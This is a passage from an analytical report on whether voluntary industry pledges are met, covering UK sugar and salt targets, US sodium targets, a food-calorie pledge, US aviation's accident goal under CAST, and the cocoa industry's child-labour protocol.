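According to GAO, members of Congress had introduced bills in both houses by the end of 2008 that drew on the 2005 audit, but Congress did not reform the law until June 2016, when it passed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The EPA can now require tests by issuing an order, without years of rulemaking and without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. The act also requires the agency to evaluate high-priority chemicals by set deadlines and restrict any that it finds to pose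 an unreasonable risk.

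## Did food companies cut salt and sugar by the target dates?

Food companies mostly missed the target dates, but in most cases they had never promised to meet them. Governments set the salt and sugar targets and asked the whole industry to reach them. No company had to sign anything, so nobody could list the members, as the EPA did for its 33/50 Program, or identify a firm that had broken its word. These targets are therefore a weaker form of pledge than those carmakers and chemical makers made.

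In Britain, the average sugar content of the targeted foods sold in shops fell by 3.5%, against a goal of 20%. British salt intake fell steadily for several years, then more slowly once industry had a larger role in the programme. In the United States, the deadline for the first sodium targets passed in April 2024, but the government has not yet published its official evaluation. Sixteen American food manufacturers did keep their promise to sell fewer calories, cutting about four times as many as they had pledged, although their calorie sales were probably falling before they made the promise.

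### What the targets measure

Governments wanted companies to reformulate, or change the recipes of, foods already on sale. The argument is that shoppers have little control over what factories and restaurants put in. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Sodium Reduction in the Food Supply*, more than 70% of the sodium Americans eat comes from processed, packaged and prepared food. People usually don't notice a cut of about 10%, and their tastes adjust if the cuts come gradually. But salt also keeps microbes in check, and sugar gives chocolate and sweets much of their texture, so some recipes are much harder to change than others. A company that cuts alone may also lose customers to a saltier or sweeter rival, which is a reason to set the same target for every company.

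Most of these targets apply to a sales-weighted average, in which products that sell more count for more. Suppose a company sells 900 tonnes of a biscuit with 40 grams of sugar per 100 grams, and 100 tonnes of another with 20 grams. The simple average is 30 grams, but the sales-weighted average is 38. Taking 10 grams out of either biscuit lowers the simple average to 25, but the weighted average falls to 29 if the company changes the bestseller and only to 37 if it changes the other. With weighting, a company therefore gets little credit for changing products that few people buy.

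The drawback is the one that European carmakers met with their CO2 average: the figure can move when no recipe has changed.

### Britain's 20% cut in sugar

In 2016 the British government asked all parts of the food industry to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the ten kinds of food that contribute most to children's sugar intake. Companies could change recipes, shrink portions or steer customers towards less sugary products. The industry as a whole missed the first-year goal of 5%, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Childhood obesity* (2018).

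The final assessment, *Sugar reduction* (2022), by the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, compares the year to September 2020 with 2015. It uses a market research company's data on what households bought, so the results don't depend on companies' own reports. Food from shops had these sales-weighted averages:

| Food | Sugar in 2015 (g per 100 g) | Sugar in 2020 (g per 100 g) | Change |
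|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereals | 16.7 | 14.2 | −14.9% |
| Yogurts and fromage frais | 12.5 | 10.8 | −13.5% |
| Sweet spreads and sauces | 32.1 | 28.9 | −10.1% |
| Ice cream, lollies and sorbets | 20.5 | 19.0 | −7.2% |
| Morning goods, such as pastries and buns | 12.4 (2017) | 11.8 | −4.9% |
| Cakes | 34.1 (2017) | 33.0 | −3.2% |
| Biscuits | 31.6 | 30.6 | −3.1% |
| Sweets | 61.3 | 59.5 | −2.8% |
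| Puddings | 18.3 | 17.9 | −2.3% |
| Chocolate | 54.4 | 53.9 | −0.9% |
| All ten | 25.8 | 24.9 | −3.5% |

No category reached 20%. Breakfast cereals and yogurts came closest, and companies can take some sugar out of these foods without changing much else. The average sugar content of sweet spreads fell mostly because people bought more peanut butter, which has far less sugar than jam or chocolate spread, even though most peanut butter brands had become sweeter.

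Shifts in what people bought also distorted the comparison between branded manufacturers and supermarkets' own brands. Manufacturers cut sugar by more than supermarkets in seven of the ten categories, but their average across all ten fell by only 1.0%, compared with 6.3% for supermarkets. Manufacturers sell relatively more chocolate and sweets, and the tonnage of chocolate sold rose by 27.8% over the period. So a manufacturer could have cut sugar in most of its recipes and still barely lowered its overall average.

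Portions barely changed either. Products that people eat in one go averaged 146 calories in 2015 and 145 in 2020. The sugar content of food from cafes, restaurants and takeaways fell by 0.2% between 2017 and 2020, but this average is not weighted by sales because nobody could match sales to nutrition data for that food.

The figures are rough. The government could not test whether the changes were larger than chance would produce, and for 426 products it reused the previous year's nutrition data, which probably hid some late improvements. But errors like these are very unlikely to have hidden a 20% cut.

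It is harder to find out which companies did best, because the market research firm's terms required the government to get each company's permission before publishing its results. Of the 106 businesses it asked, 58 agreed, 5 refused and 43 did not answer. Very few of those with published results had cut sugar by 20% in any category, and some had increased it. In the braking pledge, a public table showed a carmaker at 14%, whereas food companies could keep their results unpublished by not replying.

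### More sugar in the shopping basket

The total weight of sugar sold in the ten categories rose by 7.1% between 2015 and 2020, because shops sold 8.1% more food. (With a 3.5% lower average sugar content, that much more food would contain only about 4% more sugar, so the published averages and totals probably cover slightly different sets of products.) Sugar from chocolate rose by 26.9% and from spreads by 24.5%. It fell only in yogurts (by 18.4%), breakfast cereals (11.3%) and puddings (7.5%).

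The pandemic explains part of the rise. The data include its first six months, when people stocked up and ate at home because schools, workplaces and restaurants had closed. Some of the sugar they bought replaced sugar they would otherwise have eaten out. The government could not say how much, but it noted that sales of some sugary products had been rising before the pandemic.

The programme's target was for sugar per 100 grams, so a company could meet it while selling more sugar overall. Children's teeth and weight depend on how much sugar they eat in total. The aluminium company Péchiney's promise on CO2 per unit of output had the same weakness, because its emissions could still rise if output grew.

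### The drinks that faced a tax

The assessment does not estimate what would have happened to sugar without the programme. Soft drinks are a rough comparison because the government treated them differently over the same years.

In March 2016 the UK government announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, a tax on drinks with added sugar, to start in April 2018. Producers and importers would pay 18p a litre on drinks with 5 to 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 24p on drinks with 8 grams or more, and nothing below 5 grams. The average sugar content of these drinks fell from 3.8 grams per 100 millilitres in 2015 to 2.1 grams in 2020, a cut of 46%. In 2019, before the pandemic, it was already 43.7% below its 2015 level. From 2015 to 2020, people bought 21.3% more of these drinks by volume, but the total sugar in them fell by 34.3%.

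Most of the industry acted before it owed any tax. According to *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy consultation* (2025), by the UK's tax authority and finance ministry, the two years' notice prompted some companies to start cutting sugar and others to cut it faster. Companies aimed just below the tax threshold of 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml. At the last count, 866 products had between 4 and 4.9 grams, and 89% of the soft drinks sold had less than 5.

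The gap between the 46% cut in sugar under the levy and the 3.5% cut under the voluntary request overstates the advantage of a levy. A drinks company can replace sugar with sweetener and water, but a chocolate maker needs another ingredient to replace the sugar's bulk. Some drinks companies had begun to cut sugar before the levy was announced, so not all of the 46% can be attributed to it. Results under the levy also varied widely, with average sugar content falling by 66% at Suntory and 22% at Coca-Cola.

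Milk drinks are a closer match to the soft drinks covered by the levy, since they too are mostly liquid. The government exempted them because it worried about young people's calcium intake, and in 2018 asked companies to cut their sugar by 20% by 2021. It warned in that year's obesity plan that it might extend the levy to sugary milk drinks if progress was insufficient. Packaged milk drinks had 29.7% less added sugar in 2020 than in 2017, beating the target a year early.

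| Product | What companies faced | Years | Change in average sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks with added sugar | A tax from April 2018 | 2015–20 | −46% |
| Packaged milk drinks | A 20% target, and a warning that the tax could follow | 2017–20 | −29.7% |
| Packaged milk substitutes, such as sweetened soya drinks | A 20% target | 2017–20 | −6.9% |
| Packaged blended juices | A 5% target | 2017–20 | −2.8% |
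| Milkshakes served in open cups | A 20% target | 2017–20 | +12.7% |
| Ten kinds of food in shops | A 20% target, and a general warning of further action | 2015–20 | −3.5% |

Sugar in milk drinks and in taxed soft drinks fell at about the same rate, roughly 11% or 12% a year. HMRC and the Treasury describe the milk drinks' cut as considerably less than the 46% for taxed drinks, but milk drinks had three years and soft drinks nearly five. On this evidence, a specific warning of a tax worked about as well as the tax itself.

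Two of the other rows make it less likely that milk drinks were just following a wider trend. Sugar in juices, which faced no warning of a tax, fell about half as far as the government had asked. Milkshakes sold in cafes got sweeter, and the levy would not have reached them because it covers only packaged drinks. Milk substitutes complicate this explanation, because they were exempt from the levy for the same reasons as milk drinks, yet their sugar hardly fell. The 2018 warning named only milk drinks, so perhaps the makers of soya and oat drinks thought it did not apply to them. The numbers of products are small, and a few big brands could account for much of the difference.

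### What the government did next

In its 2018 plan, the government said it would "not shy away from further action, including mandatory and fiscal levers" if voluntary programmes failed. The industry then missed the food target by a wide margin, but the government did not extend the levy to food, and it excluded food from the scope of its 2025 review of the levy.

The government did act on milk drinks, which had beaten their target. HMRC and HM Treasury announced that the exemption for milk drinks and milk substitutes with added sugar will end on 1 January 2028, with an allowance for the sugar naturally present in milk. The government's reasons were that many of the drinks were still high in sugar, progress was uneven, and young people get only 3.5% of their calcium from them. Its 2025 consultation still relied on data from 2020, the year before the deadline, although an answer to Parliament,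 in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, had said that a final assessment of milk drinks would probably appear in 2024.

A food company might conclude from this that whether it beats or misses a voluntary target has no effect on whether a tax follows. That would give companies less reason to meet the targets of the next voluntary programme, even if each decision was sensible by itself.

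Campaigners now want disclosure to be compulsory. Sustain, an alliance of food campaign groups, has published a call from the Obesity Health Alliance for the government to go ahead with mandatory reporting of healthy food sales, with clear targets. Mandatory reporting would at least remove the need to ask 106 companies for permission.

### Salt in Britain before and after 2011

Britain's salt programme is older than its sugar programme and started much better. The Food Standards Agency, an independent government body, ran it. In 2006 the agency set voluntary targets for over 80 food categories, with clear timetables and progressively lower salt levels (*Top Sodium Food Sources in the American Diet*). *Salt reduction in the United Kingdom* (He, Brinsden and MacGregor, 2014) reports that average salt intake in England fell from 9.5 grams a day in 2000–01 to 8.1 grams in 2011, a cut of about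 15%.

These figures come from surveys in which people collect their urine for 24 hours, the most reliable way to estimate how much salt someone eats. Few voluntary pledges have a measure this close to the harm itself. But salt intake also depends on factors such as public awareness campaigns and how much salt people add at the table, so not all of the fall is due to reformulation.

In 2011 a new government moved salt into the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership in which companies signed up to pledges and reported on their own progress. Industry gained more freedom over setting and monitoring the targets. Laverty and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake, cardiovascular disease and gastric cancer burdens*, compared the trend in salt intake before and after that change:

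| | Yearly fall in salt intake, 2003–2010 | Yearly fall after 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 g a day | 0.11 g a day |
| Women | 0.12 g a day | 0.07 g a day |

The yearly fall in salt intake almost halved for both men and women. After five years at the slower pace, the average man would be eating nearly half a gram more salt a day than under the old trend. Laverty and colleagues used a disease model to estimate that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 extra cases of stomach cancer in England between 2011 and 2018.

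Evaluators often use this kind of trend projection for pledges. Its usual weakness is that companies tend to make the easiest cuts first, so the fall might have slowed whoever was in charge. The surveys were also several years apart, so each trend is drawn from only a few points, and the estimated number of illnesses assumes that the old pace would have continued. Still, the trend changes when one would expect it to if supervision mattered, and the pattern is the same for men and women.

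Public Health England's *Salt targets 2017* (2018) found that the food industry had met 52% of the average salt targets that the government set in 2014 for 2017. Supermarkets met 73% of theirs and manufacturers 37%.

### America's sodium targets

The United States began much later. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, has been urging the FDA to act on salt for nearly 50 years (CSPI, 2025). In 2015 it sued the agency for not responding to an earlier petition, and in 2016 the FDA published draft two-year and ten-year targets.

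The FDA issued its final short-term sodium targets in October 2021 and gave companies until April 2024 to meet them. The goal was to cut average intake of sodium, the part of salt that raises blood pressure, from 3,400 milligrams a day (about 8.6 grams of salt) to 3,000. The recommended limit is 2,300. The targets cover packaged and restaurant food in more than 150 categories, but companies don't sign up to them or report on them.

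In August 2024 the FDA published early results in *Sodium Reduction in the U.S. Food Supply 2010-2022*. The report found that 40% of food categories had already reached their target or were within 10% of it, and called the results "encouraging".

| | Sodium fell | Sodium rose | No change (less than 2% either way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged food categories | More than 60% | 25% | 12% |
| Restaurant food categories | 35% | 49% | 16% |
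| All categories | More than 50% | 34% | 14% |

The FDA's comparison of 2022 with 2010 is weak evidence of what the targets achieved, because companies did not have the final targets until October 2021, about eleven years into that twelve-year period. The 2016 draft may have prompted some cuts, but nobody can separate those from cuts companies made for other reasons. The 2010 baseline lets the programme count all these cuts, whatever their cause, as the 1988 baseline did for the 33/50 programme.

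"Within 10%" is also a generous margin, because the overall aim was to cut intake by only about 12%. If a food had 1,000 milligrams of sodium in 2010 and its target was 12% lower, at 880, it would be within 10% of the target at 968 milligrams, a cut of just over 3%. Category targets vary, but some foods may be in the 40% without having changed much.

The same data did not show that companies had missed the deadline, because the latest figures were from 2022, more than a year before it. Some coverage assumed they had, including FoodNavigator-USA's *FDA Phase II sodium reduction goals could reduce daily intake by 20%* (2024), which reported that most categories had missed it.

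CSPI objected that the FDA had reported the direction of the changes but not their size. Its researchers, with colleagues at two medical schools, analyzed the FDA's public data and published their results in the medical journal JAMA. According to CSPI's *Little evidence of sodium reduction in food supply despite ‘encouraging’ data*, the median change across all categories was a 3% decrease. Sodium had risen by 25% or more in 11 categories, mostly restaurant foods, and had fallen by that much in only seven. The researchers asked the FDA to put all of its data in a public database, so that outsiders could identify the worst companies, and to consider mandatory targets if the next round failed too. By their count, 19 other countries have mandatory targets.

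CSPI is a campaign group that wanted stronger action long before it saw these numbers, but its reanalysis uses the FDA's own figures, and the FDA's table also shows restaurants doing badly. Restaurants matter because Americans get about a third of their calories away from home. The FDA suggests that restaurants may lag because they depend on suppliers for lower-sodium ingredients.

### Did new products have less sodium?

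Only one study, presented at a nutrition conference in July 2026, compares foods from before and after the final targets. Kenny Kusnadi of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues used a commercial database of products introduced in the United States from 2015 to 2025. They chose nine categories that contribute much of the sodium Americans eat, including bread, pizza, meat products, snacks and soup.

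ConsultantLive's *FDA-Issued Sodium Targets Ineffective in Reducing Dietary Salt Intake* reports that the average sodium content of products released before and after October 2021 differed by about 1 milligram per 100 grams. The margin of error runs from a fall of 16 milligrams to a rise of 13, which rules out an average cut of much more than 3% for a food with 500 milligrams per 100 grams. Only meat products had clearly less sodium, by 78 milligrams, and Kusnadi said that sodium had risen in four other categories.

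This study is stronger evidence than the FDA's on whether the targets changed what companies did, because it covers the right years. But it looks only at new products and weights them equally. A soup maker that cut the salt in its bestselling tomato soup and launched three salty soups that sold poorly would look bad in this study but good in a sales-weighted average. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't rule out that sodium would have risen without the targets. Matti Marklund, the senior author, takes the result as further evidence that voluntary targets are less effective. He suggests mandatory targets with financial consequences for companies that don't comply, but the study did not test those.

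### The missing evaluation

The FDA promised in August 2024 to publish a formal evaluation once it had the 2024 data. In a rule on salt substitutes on 13 October 2026, it said the progress report would come later that year (Crawford, 2026, *FDA eases salt-substitute rules amid MAHA push for healthier foods*). There was no sign of it by early December, more than two and a half years after the deadline.

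The second round of targets has stalled too. In August 2024, the FDA published a draft that would cut sodium intake to about 2,750 milligrams a day, 20% below the earlier level. Companies would have three years to meet the targets once they were final, but they were still a draft in October 2026. When the first targets came out in 2021, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quoted CSPI's president, Peter Lurie, as saying that mandatory cuts would be "on the table" if the targets disappointed. That threat seems unlikely to worry companies while the FDA has not said whether the first round worked.

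The October 2026 rule removes one obstacle that the government had created. The FDA sets legal recipes, known as standards of identity, for many common foods, including some kinds of bread, cheese and canned fish. Many of these standards required or allowed salt but did not allow a substitute. The new rule permits salt substitutes in 139 of these foods. The FDA proposed the change in April 2023, a year before the first deadline, and finished it two and a half years after that deadline. Some companies could therefore fairly say that they had lacked a legal way to use one of the main tools for cutting sodium.

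### The promise to sell 1.5 trillion fewer calories

Under the Healthy Weight Commitment of 2010, sixteen companies, including Coca-Cola, PepsiCo, Kraft and Nestlé's American business, pledged to sell a trillion fewer calories by 2012 and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015.

Researchers at the University of North Carolina, funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, evaluated the pledge by combining supermarket sales data with the products' nutrition labels. Ng, Slining and Popkin (2014), in *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, found that the sixteen companies sold 6.4 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, a fall of 10.6%. That was more than six times the target for 2012 and more than four times the target for 2015.

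A result so far above the target suggests the target was too low. If 6.4 trillion calories is 10.6% of what the companies sold in 2007, they sold about 60 trillion that year and pledged to cut that by 2.5% over eight years. The pledged cut of 1.5 trillion calories a year is about 13 calories per person per day, or roughly a bite of an apple. The companies also announced the pledge three years into the eight-year period, and those three years included a deep recession in which families spent less on groceries.

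Ng and Popkin tested this in a companion article the same year. They tracked what American households with children bought from 2000 to 2012, and used purchases before the pledge and economic conditions to predict what would have happened without it. Calories from packaged food had already been falling for years, and after the pledge they fell by less than predicted. On this comparison, the pledge had no visible effect.

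Calories from the sixteen companies' products did, however, fall by 78 per person per day between 2007 and 2012, compared with 11 for other national brands. This might mean that the companies in the pledge tried harder. But they also sold much of the country's sugary soda, which Americans were already drinking less of, and the comparison starts three years before the pledge. Ng and Popkin may have predicted too large a decline, because they had only two years of data after the pledge and no decline can continue at the same speed forever.

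A real cut in the calories these sixteen companies sold would not necessarily mean that people ate less. The pledge counted only what the companies sold in shops, so if a family replaced a Kraft dinner with a supermarket's own brand or a takeaway, the companies' total would fall even if the family ate just as many calories.

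## Why did US aviation reach its accident target while the cocoa industry kept missing its child-labour deadlines?

US aviation missed its target as originally measured, though it came much closer than the cocoa industry did. In 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% within ten years. By 2007 the rate had fallen by 56% to 65%, depending on the source. A higher figure, 83%, is for the fall in the risk of dying on a flight, and it covers the period to 2008.

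Chocolate makers promised in 2001 to have a system by 2005 for certifying cocoa as free of the worst forms of child labour. They moved that date to 2008 and then to 2010. They later joined a promise to cut such labour by 70% by 2020, but hazardous child labour became more common.

### How airlines and their regulator chose what to fix

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. Robert Matthews, an analyst at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, described the response in AeroSafety World (2007). In 1997 airlines, aircraft makers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and adopted the commission's goal. CAST is voluntary, and people sometimes propose it as a model for AI developers. An industry official and a government official chair it together, and each member sends someone senior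 enough to commit the organisation to specific work.

CAST started with the accidents that killed the most people. One kind was "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working plane into the ground or water. The method went like this:

1. Analysts listed the serious accidents from 1987 to 1996 and assigned each to a single type.
2. For each type, a team took some well-documented accidents, wrote out the events in order and noted every point where something had gone wrong. For controlled flight into terrain it used ten accident reports.
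3. The team proposed fixes for those points and scored how well each would work. It came up with 106 for controlled flight into terrain, and a later team had 192 for accidents during approach and landing.
4. Another team threw out fixes that cost too much, took too long or were otherwise impractical, and merged the best of the rest. Those 298 fixes became 13 projects.
5. Each project got a plan saying which organisation would do what, by when and at what cost.
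6. A permanent group of data analysts ranked the projects by how much risk they would remove and tracked whether members carried them out.

To see how the ranking works, suppose a past crash has a severity score of 10, and analysts think a warning device would have had a 60% chance of preventing it. The device is worth 6 points on that crash once every airliner has it, and 3 when half do. Adding up the points over all the accidents on the list gives the share of past risk the project removes.

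By October 2007, CAST members had completed 40 of its 65 projects. Many of the projects covered routine matters such as standard crew procedures, pilot training and better cockpit displays.

According to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), the tracking at first lacked the detail to show whether members were keeping their commitments, and only one of the five teams whose fixes were under way had a numerical measure for judging them. The Department of Transportation measured progress by accidents per hour flown, while the FAA, which is part of the department, used accidents per departure. GAO preferred the FAA's measure because most accidents happen during takeoff or landing.

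As crashes became rarer, airlines had fewer to learn from, so they began to study ordinary flights. US Airways copied the data going to its planes' flight recorders and found that many planes were approaching Charlotte too fast and too steeply. This had not caused a crash, but similar approaches had played a part in two thirds of 76 landing accidents and serious incidents worldwide, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported. The FAA changed the approach procedure. A shared database now holds information from operators that account for 99% of US airline flying, according to FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), and staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment.

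### How close did aviation come?

| Measure | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents per departure, three-year average (the original goal) | 1994–96 to 2007 | about 56% |
| Fatal accidents, as the Department of Transportation reported them | 1994–96 to 2007 | 63% |
| Risk removed, by CAST's own model | to 2007 | 73% |
| Risk of dying, as the FAA reported it | 1998 to 2008 | 83% |
| Deaths per year | 1994–96 to the three years ending in 2007 | 89% |

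The Department of Transportation recorded the target as "not met" in *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met*. The 2007 rate was 0.022 fatal accidents per 100,000 departures, and the target was 0.010. If 0.010 was 80% below the baseline, the baseline was about 0.05 and the rate fell by 56%. The department's figure of a 63% fall probably comes from counting accidents without adjusting for the number of flights.

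CAST's 73% is an estimate of how much of the risk in old accidents the completed projects would have removed, so nobody can check it against actual crashes.

The interim targets gave little warning of the miss. In early 2003 the FAA's head, Marion Blakey, called the goal "well on track" (ALPA's *Safer Skies*), and White House figures show that aviation beat each yearly target until 2005. But the targets fell by only 0.005 a year until 2006, then by 0.008 in the final year, from 0.018 to 0.010. Because the rate is a three-year average, even a perfect 2007 could have lowered it that much only if the year it replaced had been unusually bad. By then the actual rate was rising, after accidents at Chicago's Midway airport and in Lexington, Kentucky.

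The verdict on whether the industry met its target is also a bit arbitrary, because fatal accidents are rare. CAST's cost figures imply around 11.7 million flights a year, so the target allowed roughly one fatal accident a year, and the actual rate meant two or three. The measure counts every fatal accident equally. By early October 2007, the year's only fatal accident on a US airliner was the death of a mechanic who fell while closing the door of a parked plane.

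In the 2008 financial year, just after missing a target, the FAA replaced the accident rate with the number of deaths per 100 million people on board. The timing is suspicious, but Blakey had said in 2006 that the FAA was looking for new measures (FlightGlobal), and deaths are closer to what passengers care about.

### Would flying have become safer anyway?

The earlier trend suggests that the fatal accident rate for large airlines would otherwise have stayed level. GAO found that the rate had dropped sharply by the 1960s and then barely changed for three decades.

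The 1994–96 baseline exaggerates the fall in deaths, because an average of 266 people a year died in that period, compared with about 176 a year over the decade 1988–97. The number of accidents in 1994–96 was not unusually high, so the accident rate is a fairer measure.

Other things changed besides CAST. In March 1997 the FAA began to hold commuter planes with ten or more seats to the stricter rules for large airliners. New planes had more reliable engines. In March 2000 the FAA finalised a rule requiring equipment that warns pilots of terrain ahead. GAO found that airlines had begun to install this equipment before the rule was final and before CAST's team had issued its final report. The airlines may have been following CAST's work, preparing for the rule or simply buying a good device. The FAA credits new aircraft and regulations along with CAST for the 83%.

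Flying also became safer in the rest of the world. William Voss, president of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, calculated that at the 1996 accident rate there would have been 30 major accidents worldwide in 2006. There were 11, 63% fewer, about the same as the American improvement. CAST may have contributed to this, because China and other countries adopted its projects. The worldwide improvement may also mean that better equipment would have made American flying much safer anyway. Accident figures for single years vary a lot by chance, but nobody seems to have made a better estimate of what would have happened without CAST.

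### The follow-on target for 2025

The FAA next aimed to halve the death rate by 2025. CAST similarly aimed to cut fatality risk by another 50% between 2010 and 2025.

The FAA's target was very loose. Its limit for 2008 was 8.7 deaths per 100 million people on board, and the first result was 0.4, already far below the 2025 limit of 4.4 (FAA, *Portfolio of Goals FY 2009*). Over a later five-year period, results ranged from 0.1 to 0.76, against limits of 5.7 to 6.7 (*Increase Aviation Safety*, 2021).

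In January 2025, PSA Airlines Flight 5342 collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing all 64 people on the airliner. The follow-on target for the end of that September, set out in *Aviation Safety*, was a rate below 4.4 deaths per 100 million people carried. US airlines carry roughly a billion people a year, so this collision alone would put the rate at about six. By that rough count, aviation missed the follow-on target too, after seventeen years in which meeting it had required almost nothing.

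The crash also exposed a weakness in CAST's reliance on past accidents, which GAO had warned in 2000 may not predict future ones. CAST had first dealt with the types of accident that killed the most people, and had left mid-air collisions to a team for "remaining risk".

### What the chocolate industry promised, and how the promise shrank

In 2000 and 2001, British and American journalists reported on child slavery on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire. Senator Tom Harkin and Representative Eliot Engel negotiated an agreement with the chocolate industry and dropped planned legislation in return for its signature. The Harkin-Engel Protocol of September 2001 covered the "worst forms" of child labour, a category in international law that includes slavery, trafficking and hazardous work. Harkin told the Senate that the protocol would produce a credible public certification system within four years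 (Congressional Record (2002)).

| Agreed in | Deadline | What the industry was to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | July 2005 | Industry-wide standards certifying that cocoa was free of the worst forms of child labour |
| 2005 | July 2008 | Certification covering half of the cocoa-farming areas of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana |
| 2008 | End of 2010 | Independently verified certification across both countries' cocoa-growing areas |
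| 2010 | 2020 | A 70% cut in the worst forms of child labour in both countries, promised jointly with their governments |

Two months before the first deadline, the International Labor Rights Fund, a campaign group, wrote in *Child Labor in Agriculture* (2005) that the industry was "nowhere near meeting its obligations". The 2005 agreement then limited the work to half of the cocoa areas in two countries.

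The meaning of certification also narrowed. In 2001 it meant attesting that cocoa came from farms without these abuses. By 2008 the parties described it as a public account of labour practices in the cocoa sector. An accurate report that a third of children were doing hazardous work could meet the later definition, though it would have proved failure under the earlier one.

In June 2008, two weeks before the second deadline, the parties agreed on full coverage by the end of 2010. The new commitment was wider than the 2005 promise and required independent checks. An oversight report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oversight of public and private initiatives* called the Protocol "a catalyst for action" but judged the industry still far from its 2010 target.

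The fourth promise replaced the certification goal with a 70% reduction in the harm itself, which would still leave 30% of the problem after nineteen years. The companies now shared responsibility with two governments, and no single company had its own part of the reduction to deliver. European carmakers also had no individual targets under their pledge on average CO2 emissions.

### What the 2020 survey found

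NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed cocoa-growing areas of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana in 2018–19 for the US Department of Labor. It estimated that 1.56 million children were in child labour in cocoa, 790,000 in Côte d'Ivoire and 770,000 in Ghana. About 95% were doing hazardous work, according to the International Cocoa Initiative's *Technical summary of 2018/9 NORC Survey*. Such work includes using machetes, carrying heavy loads and handling pesticides.

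The share of children in farming households who were in child labour rose from 31% in 2008–09 to 45% in 2018–19, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported. A 70% cut from 31% would have lowered it to about 9%. The promise covered only the worst forms of child labour, but those make up nearly all of the total, and hazardous work alone rose by 13 percentage points.

Two findings are more favourable to the industry. Cocoa production in the two countries grew by 62% over the decade, which created more work on farms. And NORC (2020) found no increase in hazardous child labour between 2013–14 and 2018–19, and suggested that efforts to reduce it might be working. That is possible, but hazardous child labour stayed level rather than falling, and the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show why the rise stopped.

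The Protocol had no penalty for missing its 2005 or 2020 deadline. In June 2021 the US Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit against Nestlé and Cargill by six Malians who said that traffickers had enslaved them as children on Ivorian cocoa farms. The court held that the companies' general decisions in the United States were too weakly linked to the abuses abroad. In 2024 the EU adopted a ban on products made with forced labour, which will apply from December 2027. The ban covers children forced to work, but probably not most of the 1.48 million children in hazardous work, many of whom work on their own families' farms.

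### Why the results differed

Comparing the two industries can't isolate a single cause, especially because aviation had nearly every advantage. But episodes within each industry's history help to test the explanations separately.

Control over the outcome clearly matters. Airlines train the pilots, manufacturers design the planes, and the FAA runs air traffic control, so CAST's members could carry out almost every fix themselves. Chocolate companies buy from farms that they mostly neither own nor run. Where these farms are, around 80% of children aged 5 to 17 do some kind of work, according to the Institute of Development Studies, and much of it is legal. To reduce child labour, a company would have to change what families do, which depends on their income and whether there is a school nearby.

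This explains the 2020 failure better than the earlier ones. Until 2010 the industry had promised a certification system, which companies can control much more than the behaviour of farming families. It still missed the 2005 date. Conditions were hard, and the Congressional Research Service's *Child Labor in West African Cocoa Production* (2005) reports that some observers thought conflict and instability would hinder any effort. But the industry knew what cocoa farming was like when it chose that date.

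Aviation also had far better data. Officials already investigated every fatal crash, so CAST could build its baseline within months and sort the deaths by cause. The cocoa industry signed seven years before the survey that became the baseline for its 70% reduction target. Errors in weighting the earlier surveys also prevented anyone from comparing the number of children between rounds, though the percentages were still comparable.

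Good data are not enough to prevent accidents. After the 2025 collision, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, said the FAA had access to three years of voluntary safety reports and had not acted on them (AIN, 2025).

Crashes are expensive for airlines, which gives them a financial reason to prevent accidents. CAST estimated that the risk of accidents cost an average of $90 per flight and that its plan would cut this to $32, saving more than $670 million a year. It put the plan's cost at $540 million over 13 years, so the plan would pay for itself even if CAST had overstated the savings tenfold. A crash at one airline also scares passengers away from others, so each airline has a reason to care about its competitors' safety and less temptation to free ride.

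A chocolate company loses no money directly when a child is injured by a machete on a cocoa farm. Shoppers can't trace the injury to a particular bar of chocolate, and campaigns that hurt brands tend to hurt the whole industry. Fixing the problem would cost money straight away, and a company that paid farmers more would have to compete with others that did not.

The last difference is the regulator. The FAA sat on CAST and could turn a recommendation into a rule, as it did with terrain warnings. Its inspectors can also increase their surveillance of an airline that has not considered the risks CAST identified, so an airline can't easily ignore a voluntary project. Harkin and Engel had no authority over farms in West Africa. They could threaten companies selling chocolate in America with legislation, but they gave up that threat when the industry signed, and they accepted a later deadline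 each time one approached or passed.

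## How often are voluntary targets met across many agreements?

The rate depends on which targets one counts. Among 1,041 companies with climate targets for 2020, at least 61% reported success. In the largest survey of voluntary schemes of all kinds, about two thirds missed most of their targets. Estimates of how much agreements add to what firms would have done anyway are more consistent. The effect is usually small, and often too small to detect.

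The table applies the three tests to the pledges examined so far: whether firms kept the pledge, whether they did more than they would have done without it, and whether harm fell. Governments set the sugar, salt and sodium targets, so for those, "kept" means the industry reached them.

| Pledge | Deadline | Target | Result at the deadline | Kept? | More than without it? | Did harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
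| Automatic braking, US cars | August 2023 | 95% of production | At least 95% at all 20 firms | Yes | Probably, at the slower firms | Yes |
| Automatic braking, heavier US trucks | August 2026 | 95% of all vehicles up to 10,000 lb | All five firms qualified | Yes, as written | Unclear | Not measured |
| Crash compatibility, US | September 2009 | All eligible light trucks | All, by firms' own certification | Yes | Unclear | For SUVs, not pickups |
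| Rear-seat reminders, US | Model year 2025 | 95% of production | No public tally | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
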